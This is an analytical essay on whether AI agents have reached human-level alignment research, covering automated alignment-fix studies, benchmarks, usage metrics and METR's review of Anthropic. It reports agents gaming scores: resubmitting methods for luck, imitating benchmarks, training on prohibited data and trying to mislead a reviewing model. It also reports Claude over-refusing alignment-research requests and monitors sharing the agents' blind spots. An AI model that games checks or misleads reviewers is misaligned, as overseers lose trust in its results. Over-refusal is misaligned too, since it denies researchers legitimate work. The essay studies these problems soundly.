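Anthropic says in its summary of the study that Claude improved the benchmarks for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The appendix supports the weaker claim that the fixes did not cause a collapse on the three tests. A loss in following instructions matters for alignment because doing what users ask is part of what many people mean by the word.

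### The comparison with 28 researchers

For the human baseline, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the team then implemented each idea and trained the model three times. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

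The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 10.9 hours). Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, less than one hour of a researcher's time, but this excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

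However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A method scored zero if it made no progress on even one benchmark, and a researcher who had seen one set of results might have noticed this problem in an otherwise good method. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. For these two failures, the 6.4-hour average counts the time until the agents had any valid method that scored above zero. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average.

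The study also compared the best of about 150 agent methods with the best of one to seven human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average through luck alone. The hidden benchmark and the audit make it unlikely that luck explains the agents' improvements over the untrained models, but the comparison with people used the scores that the agents had been optimizing.

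The times in the table suggest that the agents did not begin with better ideas than the researchers. On jailbreaks, they needed 14.5 hours, and probably dozens of attempts, to beat a human idea that had closed 10% of the gap. Their advantage was being able to keep trying. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

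It is less clear how much the agents need people to suggest where to start. In the weak-teacher study, different starting points helped a great deal. In the August study, human ideas did not help, even when each of five agents received a different one. This may be because the agents shared a literature survey. When the team removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

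The agents mostly improved published techniques. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. Converging on one approach may be efficient when bad ideas can be quickly detected with a benchmark.

### Cheating and the choice of monitor

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, and the team did not use any of them as its reported method.

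The rate is low, but it counts only cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on getting a high score might try harder.

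### A weaker model training a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried bootstrapping on a small scale. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, and the early version of Opus scored 158.

Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, reached 72%.

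This is encouraging for bootstrapping, since a slightly weaker model did much of the measured work in under three days. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score directly, while Anthropic's training also had to cover behavior outside the ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also tested bootstrapping under some of the easiest conditions it is likely to have, because the two models were very close in ability and people could still inspect the training data and understand the audit.

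### From "reliably" to "well-characterized"

The later version of the August paper reports the same experiments and main results but makes narrower claims. The August title included the claim that automated researchers could "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which in practice means failures that someone has already noticed, defined and found a way to measure.

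The abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, which better fits the drops in instruction-following. It also describes the human proposals as "one-shot", meaning that the researchers could not revise them. The August introduction said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. The later version says that this was decided by benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, rather than by open-ended human judgment.

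The last change is important because people still had to use their judgment. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers, and decided whether it measured what they wanted. Agents could not have corrected a mistake at that stage by trying more methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise research that concerns Bowkis and colleagues, or to new and rare failures that have no benchmark.

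### Looking inside models and finding hidden behavior

Interpretability is a useful comparison because agents have to decide what their measurements mean. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested this in *SAEScientist-Bench* using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Agents had to search 131,072 features for the one that best represented a concept such as Portuguese, job postings or cats.

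To find a feature that represented a concept, an agent wrote sample texts, saw which features responded, and submitted one. Tan and colleagues then measured how strongly the feature responded compared with others, whether it responded only to the right texts, and whether boosting it made the model express the concept. Reference features, taken from a public library or selected by experts, averaged 85.6 out of 100 over the three measures. The best of ten agent configurations, running on the model Kimi K3, averaged 65.8.

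The agents were nearly as good as the reference at finding features that responded to the right texts, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. But a feature that responds to Portuguese text may not make the model more likely to write Portuguese, and the agents were much worse at finding features that changed the model's behavior. Their best score on that measure was 31.5, against 57.8 for the reference.

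Some failures came from misreading good experiments. To find a feature that detects Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then chose a feature that had responded more strongly to the English sentence than to the Portuguese one. On another task, the same model carefully tested a supposed cat feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", found that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

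The gap in overall scores does not exactly measure the difference between agents and people, because no human researchers did the task under the same conditions and the reference features automatically score 100 on one of the three measures. The automatic score does not explain the agents' weakness in changing behavior. The agents' ranking closely followed the models' ranking on a general intelligence index (correlation 0.8), which suggests that better general-purpose models will also be better at this work.

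Agents have also made progress in interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes several explanations for a feature and tests them against each other. Its explanations were better than those a model gave in one attempt. But it can be difficult to tell whether an explanation is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's work with human explanations from six earlier research tasks. The two often appeared to agree, but the paper found problems with using agreement as a test. If the human explanation is incomplete, for example, an agent would lose marks for finding something new.

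An audit's success is easier to judge if researchers plant the behavior themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an agent try to discover them with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that helped it question the model from the outside. Tools that exposed relevant evidence did not always help, because the agent sometimes used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) likewise found that current tools for examining a model's internal workings do not clearly improve how well interpretability agents perform.

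In several of these cases, the agent had the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion or none. The scoring server in the Anthropic studies made such mistakes less harmful, because an agent that misunderstood why a method worked would still see whether the score had gone up.

### Judging and planning research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to research taste. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the benchmark's 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement among humans was 77%.

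With so few pairs, Fable 5's plausible range is about 50% to 70%, so it may have been only slightly better than guessing and was probably worse than the humans. The benchmark can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments they reported strong confidence in, so it probably leaves out many of the hardest choices.

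The LessWrong post *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a test of how well models plan experiments. The experimenters took four alignment papers, hid everything but the main finding, and gave models up to 64 attempts to propose the missing experiments. Together, the models proposed all eight experiments from one paper, but two of seven from another, which studied models that misbehave only under certain conditions.

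This is weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do, because the sample was only four papers, another AI model judged the matches, and a commenter pointed out an error in the original claims about which papers the models had memorized. A model could also propose an excellent experiment that the human authors had not thought of and get no credit for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers. General ability did not help here as it did in the search for features.

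*Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, examined benchmark creation, which people had done for the agents in both Anthropic studies. When humans and agents created benchmarks together, human direction was still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Current agents were also poor at finding where a piece of research had gamed its measure. These weaknesses are serious in a system meant to choose its own tests, because it might choose a bad test and then fail to notice that its own methods were exploiting it.

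### How this compares with "human-level"

The four readings of "human-level" give different results, partly because most of these experiments tested only a small part of a researcher's job.

| Reading | Best evidence in favor | Main evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of tasks** | Agents proposed, coded, ran and analyzed the experiments in both Anthropic studies | People chose the problems and validated the measures | Unknown, because the studies do not give people's total hours |
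| **Every task at top-expert level** | Agents beat human baselines on problems with a clear score | Agents did worse at judging proposals and interpreting features | Not met |
| **Colleague** | Agents found better methods than 28 researchers proposed, at $4 an hour | People still had to supply good measures and watch for cheating | Plausible for an engineer, not for a research lead |
| **Team output** | Nine agents outscored two people on one problem | People designed the project, and the production trial showed no clear gain | Not met |

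The share of tasks is hard to estimate even for a single study. If a person would need a day for each of the 1,601 methods in the August study, the agents did more than six years of human work. The researchers had perhaps 40 to 60 benchmarks to validate. Reading about 50 items for each, at a minute per item, would take roughly a week. By this count, validation was much less than 1% of the total work.

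But no human team would have tried 1,601 methods. If people had done the project, they might have tested 20, and a week of choosing and checking benchmarks would have taken a fifth of their time. The share-of-tasks reading is about the hours researchers work now, so the second calculation is fairer, and it puts the agents well below Leike's 99%.

The agents do best under the colleague reading. A team that trusted its benchmark and wanted to try a hundred ways to improve the score would have good reason to choose them over a junior engineer, but less reason to ask them which benchmark to trust. Models more capable than Opus 4.8 have appeared since and may be better at judging benchmarks, but a higher score on the same ten failures would not show that.

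An experiment to test the milestone under the team-output reading would have to begin before anyone had defined the problem. A developer could give agents and a human team the same budget and the same new model, ask each to find out what was wrong with it and fix it, and have outside researchers assess both results months later. In the Anthropic studies, people had already defined the problem when the agents started.

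## Tracking progress toward the milestone

A contest between agents and a human team, both starting from an undefined problem, would take months, so nobody could run one for every new model. Developers and outside evaluators mostly use indicators that are easier to collect, such as hours of use, success rates and staff opinions. Most of these cover AI research as a whole, and how much they show about alignment research depends on how similar it is to other AI research.

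### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, a measure of running time. It added up the hours that agents ran for its research organization, including agents started by other agents, and converted the total into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'.

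The ratio shows how quickly people adopted the tools, but not how much they gained from them. An agent that takes three hours to do a job adds three times as much to the total as one that does the same job in an hour. Spending has the same weakness. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

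What the agents produced is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organization. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analyzing experiments, to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. A good plan takes far fewer words than the program that carries it out, and a human research lead's plans would also be a small share of what a team writes, so the agents' small share of planning doesn't prove that they plan badly.

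Code is easy to count but hard to convert into research. In a note on Anthropic, where researchers were producing eight times as much code as before, METR (2026) tried several economic models of the relationship. In the simplest, if coding used to take a share β of researchers' time and the amount of code grows by a factor of M, the amount of research grows by:

M^β

If coding took half of researchers' time, eight times as much code would mean about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5). If it took a quarter, the increase would be to about 1.7 times as much (8^0.25). The estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and leaves out any help researchers get with other tasks.

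### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI also has an AI system review its researchers' sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and decide whether the agent succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, although most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help.

A November update showed that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, Udinmwen reports. Their performance was very uneven. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference (running a trained model).

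Success rates are better evidence of ability than hours are, but they depend on which tasks researchers choose to give an agent. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate could stay flat while the agents become much more capable. It could also rise just because researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

For alignment research, a bigger problem is that OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, since a success rate requires known outcomes, but it probably removes many of the fuzzy tasks. For example, if a researcher asks an agent whether a honeypot is a good test of a model's character, the session records are unlikely to show whether the agent's answer was right.

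Completing 46% of short tasks is also a long way from completing a project. If a project consisted of five such tasks, and success on each were independent, an agent would complete all five without help about 2% of the time. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of the well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. Nine months later, OpenAI's figures suggest that people still had a fair amount of this work to do, although not all of OpenAI's tasks were well specified and few may have concerned alignment.

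### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, similar to the one for self-driving cars, that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

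*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

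A model is therefore grading the contribution of models much like itself. It can also grade only work that leaves a record. If a researcher realizes on the way home that an experiment measures the wrong thing and cancels it the next morning, the only record might be one short Slack message.

The percentage also depends on how much extra work people give to AI. Suppose a team does 100 hours of work and AI leads 26 of them. The team then has its agents run 50 more hours of experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. AI now leads 76 of 150 hours, or 51%, even though the people are doing the same work as before.

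The increase since February is more convincing than the 26% itself. If the grader was too generous, it was probably too generous in both months, which would not explain such a large change. But the estimate covers all AI research and development, so Claude could be leading a much larger or smaller share of alignment research.

### Research taste

An agent can lead a task competently and still run the wrong experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them in order to test how well models choose. The tested model describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end AI chip and reports the results. The first model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

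The eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding model and limits. They had paid time to read up on the subject beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

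The main score, called the multiplier, is the chip time an expert needed to reach a result divided by the chip time a model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which corresponds to matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

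This is good evidence that AI has overtaken experts at one part of research taste. The comparison is fairly demanding because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human one. Separating the choice from the coding doesn't seem to have distorted the result, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both.

The models are improving much faster at reaching the experts' results than at going beyond them. The quality of the final result, ignoring how long it took, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined published methods, some modified a method, and none introduced a new one. None of the experts' submissions introduced a new method either.

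The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A safety researcher who worked that way could easily report a fix that did nothing.

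Every task had a clear, quick score, which alignment researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts might also have done worse on the harder version, which they never tried. The models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often based its tests on public data picked to resemble the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its own training data, and many of its tests predicted the real score poorly.

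The benchmark also leaves out the choice of problem. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, distinguishes strategic taste, "picking what mountain to climb on", from tactical taste, or choosing how to climb it. Only tactical taste affects the multiplier. Results from another field suggest that a model can be good at one and not the other. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

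### What colleagues think

*Alignment is not solved* reports two informal indicators from Anthropic's alignment team. Claude passes the brainstorming interview, and managers would have given up 10% to 25% of staff to keep their AI tools. Unlike OpenAI's figures, both indicators are specifically about alignment research.

The interview stopped being informative once a model that could not do the job passed it. Interviews work better for people, because someone who can discuss research well can usually also remember last week's meeting and notice when a project has gone off track. An AI system may be able to discuss research well without having those other abilities.

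The managers' answer gives a rough estimate of the tools' value. If a manager with 20 researchers would rather lose five of them than the AI tools, then for that manager, 15 people with the tools are worth at least as much as 20 without them. The tools therefore multiply the value of each person's work by at least 20/15, or 1.33. If the manager would give up only two people, the figure is 1.11. These numbers are much lower than METR's estimates based on the amount of code, although the poll is a year old and the tools have improved since.

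They also measure value rather than speed. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey of people who use AI at work. People who use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before may feel much faster without producing much that their team wanted. A manager deciding whether to give up five colleagues has to think about value. But no manager lost staff, and managers may give up hypothetical colleagues more readily than real ones.

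Careful measurements are getting harder to make. METR (2026) tried to measure how much faster software developers work with AI, and found that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it. These developers probably benefit the most from AI, so the measured speedup was probably too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

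Asking staff their opinion is easier but less reliable. Anthropic surveyed its employees about how they used its models and included the results in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic much more closely. Its staff spent 11 weeks there from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

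To test whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, METR used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR settled on a rate of about twice the earlier one, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

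Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. They thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

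Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company's reason, which was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

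METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. That is still much better than having only the company's word.

Tracking how fast models improve avoids many of the problems with counting hours or lines of code, because it measures what the research produces. But the measure lags behind the research, as METR (2026) notes elsewhere. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, and the assessment covers capabilities, not alignment research.

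### Benchmarks for alignment research

The few benchmarks that test alignment research directly cover narrow parts of it. In some, agents must uncover behavior that researchers have planted in a model, or find the feature inside a model that represents a certain concept. *TASTE*, by Baig and colleagues, tests whether a system can tell which of two research proposals is better. None of these benchmarks measures whether a system could decide what alignment researchers should work on or put together a convincing safety assessment.

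Conceptual research has even fewer benchmarks. In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt still listed benchmarks for it among useful things people could build, and added that even good ideas for them would help.

The proposal benchmark shows why such benchmarks are so hard to build. When experienced researchers first compared the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale raised it to 77%.

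This filtering left only 92 pairs, and halving the uncertainty in each model's score would take roughly 370 pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. This could mean that judgment about alignment research does not automatically improve along with other abilities, or that the benchmark is too small to detect the improvement.

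Models may not be as far behind as these scores suggest. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. They think future models could catch up with the human researchers.

Cotton-Barratt proposes tracking empirical, conceptual and direct alignment work separately, partly because a subtly misaligned system could do different amounts of damage in each. No developer has published figures divided this way. The closest is Anthropic's record of how it divides computing power between safety and other research. The company warns that this does not measure its total effort on safety, because safety research often needs much less computing power than training a new model.

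### A scorecard for December 2026

The scorecard below follows Cotton-Barratt's proposal, but divides empirical and conceptual research further because AI systems are much better at some parts than others. "Ability" compares AI systems with experienced researchers. "Autonomy" covers how much people still have to do, and "trust" covers whether they would notice if the work was wrong. The last column rates the evidence for the whole row.

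| Type of work | Ability | Autonomy | Trust | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding and running a specified experiment** (empirical) | At human level on many tasks, but weak on some complex code | Partial, with about half of short tasks needing help or failing | Fairly high, since many mistakes show up when the code runs | Good, but mostly about AI research in general (OpenAI, Udinmwen) |
| **Improving a score that people chose** (empirical) | Above the human baselines | High, for days at a time | Moderate, if people hold back a test and check for cheating | Strong (both Anthropic experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn) |
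| **Explaining a result** (empirical) | Below experts | Partial | Low to moderate, since a wrong explanation can sound right | Moderate (interpretability tests, Jaffe and Sherburn) |
| **Designing a measure** (conceptual) | Probably below experts | Low, with people supplying most of the ideas | Low, since a bad measure can produce good scores | Thin (one study of benchmark creation, four tasks with hidden scoring) |
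| **Choosing problems and aims** (conceptual) | Below experts, and possibly no better than guessing | Low, since people set the priorities | Low, since experts often disagree about the answer | Thin (92 pairs from Baig and colleagues) |
| **Making a particular model safer** (direct) | Close to Anthropic's own alignment training on one audit | High for writing training data and monitoring | Moderate while people can still read the data | Thin (one experiment, the company's own figures) |

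Most projects need several of these rows, so a high score in one doesn't make up for a low score in another. If a team chooses a bad measure, for example, better code will only help it reach the wrong answer sooner. Adding up the scores could therefore be misleading, because AI might already appear to be half an alignment researcher. Carlsmith's standard requires top-expert performance at every task, so AI's weakest row determines whether it meets the standard.

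Trust also differs from the other columns because a better model can lower it. People can catch most of the mistakes in a program they understand. If a more capable model writes programs they don't understand, they are less likely to notice its mistakes.

As the row on direct work shows, people can quickly end up seeing only a small part of what agents do. Anthropic monitors its own agents as they work, which is close to what Cotton-Barratt means by direct alignment work. In August 2026, an automatic system checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well, but the count excludes any harmful actions the system missed.

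An AI system can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with ability. Africa mentions that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research, presumably because writing a scenario about deception can look like planning to deceive. A small change in training might fix this and raise the scores in several rows at once.

The scores for choosing problems would be more convincing if they depended on how the research turned out instead of on researchers' preferences. Evaluators could ask models and people to rank the same proposals, carry out a random selection of them, and have other researchers assess the findings a year later. This would be slow and expensive, and the assessors could still share the field's blind spots, but a system could score well even if its ranking matched no one else's.

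### When a score becomes a target

Companies, employees and AI systems all change their behavior when a score starts to matter, so a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Employees whose manager wants more agent-hours can raise the number without lying by leaving agents running overnight. A company that wants AI to lead half of its research can likewise reach that figure by adding easy experiments, as in the earlier example.

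AI systems can exploit a score more thoroughly because they can try so many approaches. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked out hidden answers by watching how the score changed. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for cheating and found that the most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task prohibited.

A benchmark for judgment might fail less visibly. If a developer trained a model to agree with researchers about proposals, the model could learn to favor the detailed plans and familiar methods they like. Its score would rise, and the researchers would probably be pleased with its choices, but it might be no better at recognizing an important idea.

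Jaffe and Sherburn took several precautions against this kind of problem. They keep their tasks secret so developers can't train models on them. The tested model sees its score on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set that it never sees. An AI auditor reads the full record of each attempt, and people confirm anything it flags before discarding a submission. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models. However, it was built on Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model, so it could have shared that model's blind spots.

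A company's own indicators need different safeguards. Deciding in advance what a figure includes and what value would count as success makes it harder to adjust the definition later. Outside evaluators can check the underlying data, as METR did. The company can also publish several figures that would be hard to manipulate together. For example, if agent-hours rise but success rates do not, the extra hours may be wasted.

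Some of the most believable indicators are ones that nobody has tried to improve. OpenAI researchers have been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their regular sessions for helping people with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These changes do not measure anything precisely, but researchers are unlikely to have asked for less help to make the company's agents look good.

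An alignment team could similarly record how often later work overturns conclusions the team accepted from an AI system. A falling rate would suggest that the system's judgment was improving, provided the team kept checking old conclusions as often as before.

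## Whether it would come before or after automated capabilities research

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but no developer has published a comparable figure for alignment research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope AI systems doing AI research will find a breakthrough in alignment, while many AI safety experts fear that alignment would not speed up as much as other abilities.

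Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up the work of making AI more capable. In the other, people use AI systems they can trust to get better at handling the next ones safely. In the scenarios Carlsmith finds scariest, the capabilities loop speeds up dramatically while alignment research still depends on a few slow humans.

### Ability, use and speed-up

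Someone who asks which kind of research AI will automate first could mean any of three things:

- **Ability:** Which kind of research will an AI system first be able to do at human level, given the right tools and instructions?
- **Use:** Which kind will developers first hand over to AI systems?
- **Speed-up:** Which field will AI accelerate more?

The order can depend on whether it is judged by ability, use or speedup. Suppose that in January a developer finishes a model that is as good as its staff at both capabilities and alignment research, so neither ability came first. The developer puts the model to work on capabilities at once, because it can soon check the results with benchmarks. It then spends until June finding out whether it can trust the model's judgment about safety tests, so capabilities research comes first in use. By December, the model does 95% of the capabilities work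 but only 80% of the alignment work, so capabilities research has also sped up more.

The developer could instead have used the model only for alignment research until June. Alignment research would then have been its first use, but capabilities research might still have sped up more by the end of the year. Developers may have little control over which ability appears first, especially if the same training produces both, but they have much more control over how they use the model.

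Steven Byrnes doubts that there will be a period of automated capabilities research. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes guessed that humans would build superintelligence directly, as they built AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than anyone, and that AI coding assistants would be only a minor convenience. In this scenario, a new type of AI would become superintelligent very quickly and without much computing power, leaving little time to use an automated alignment researcher. Carlsmith admitted that he had perhaps taken the more gradual path too much for granted. AI systems have since taken over most of the coding on Anthropic's alignment team, so they look like more than a minor convenience, but Byrnes's prediction was about a different type of AI.

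### Reasons to expect it later

In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI safety for many years, made a very general argument that alignment research will be harder to automate. Dai considered how people could check each kind of research if all their other tests misled them. A company that has fooled itself about its models' capabilities will eventually find out from its revenue. Later, people could look at how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. For alignment, they have only human judgment, which may be wrong. A failure in capabilities research is also easier to recover from, because the company can always try again.

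Dai concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If it is, working harder on automating alignment research won't change that. Because there is no agreed way to estimate this risk, the people who worry about it least will push capabilities forward as fast as they can. Dai thought only laws or social pressure could slow them down.

Carlsmith replied that it was "very possible" that Dai was right about capabilities research, and was also very worried about the least cautious developers. But Carlsmith agreed only in part. In the essay, Carlsmith compares the difficulty of judging empirical alignment research to that of judging biology or physics, and is much more pessimistic about conceptual research.

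Dai's argument is more convincing about the final test than about everyday research. A company can learn very little from revenue about which of fifty experiments to run next, because revenue arrives months later and also depends on prices, advertising and competitors. Carlsmith similarly argues that it is hard to train an AI system in business strategy using profits, because they take so long to appear. Alignment and capabilities researchers therefore rely mostly on proxy measures, although only capabilities researchers can count on finding out in time which ones were bad.

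Alignment research also involves more hard-to-measure work than capabilities research. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. An AI system that gets better at research in this way will probably learn to raise a benchmark score before it learns to choose a good benchmark. This would slow the automation of both fields, but alignment more.

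Some of the fuzziest questions may be philosophical, such as how an AI system should help a user whose goals are confused. When Dai raised this in a discussion of OpenAI's plan, Leike said he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research. He could easily imagine an AI system writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. Dai replied that even a few could be a big problem.

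Commercial incentives affect how developers use research agents more than what the agents can do. More capable models bring in customers, so a developer has a financial reason to put its best research agents on capabilities first. Competition adds to the pressure. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he stresses that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right thing for the field.

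Commercial pressure could also help alignment, since companies want AI systems to do fuzzy work in fields such as medicine and will pay for better ways to judge it. Carlsmith worries that this help might come too late. When AI progress is very fast, a developer may benefit most from automating capabilities research and leave biology for later. Or it may train models on tasks with clear scores until they become good at fuzzy tasks too. That might take much more powerful models, which would be more likely to scheme.

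### Reasons to expect both at once

The strongest reason to expect automated alignment research and automated capabilities research at about the same time is that they involve much of the same work. Cotton-Barratt expects automated capabilities researchers to be able to do a great deal of empirical alignment research, and OpenAI is counting on one system to do both.

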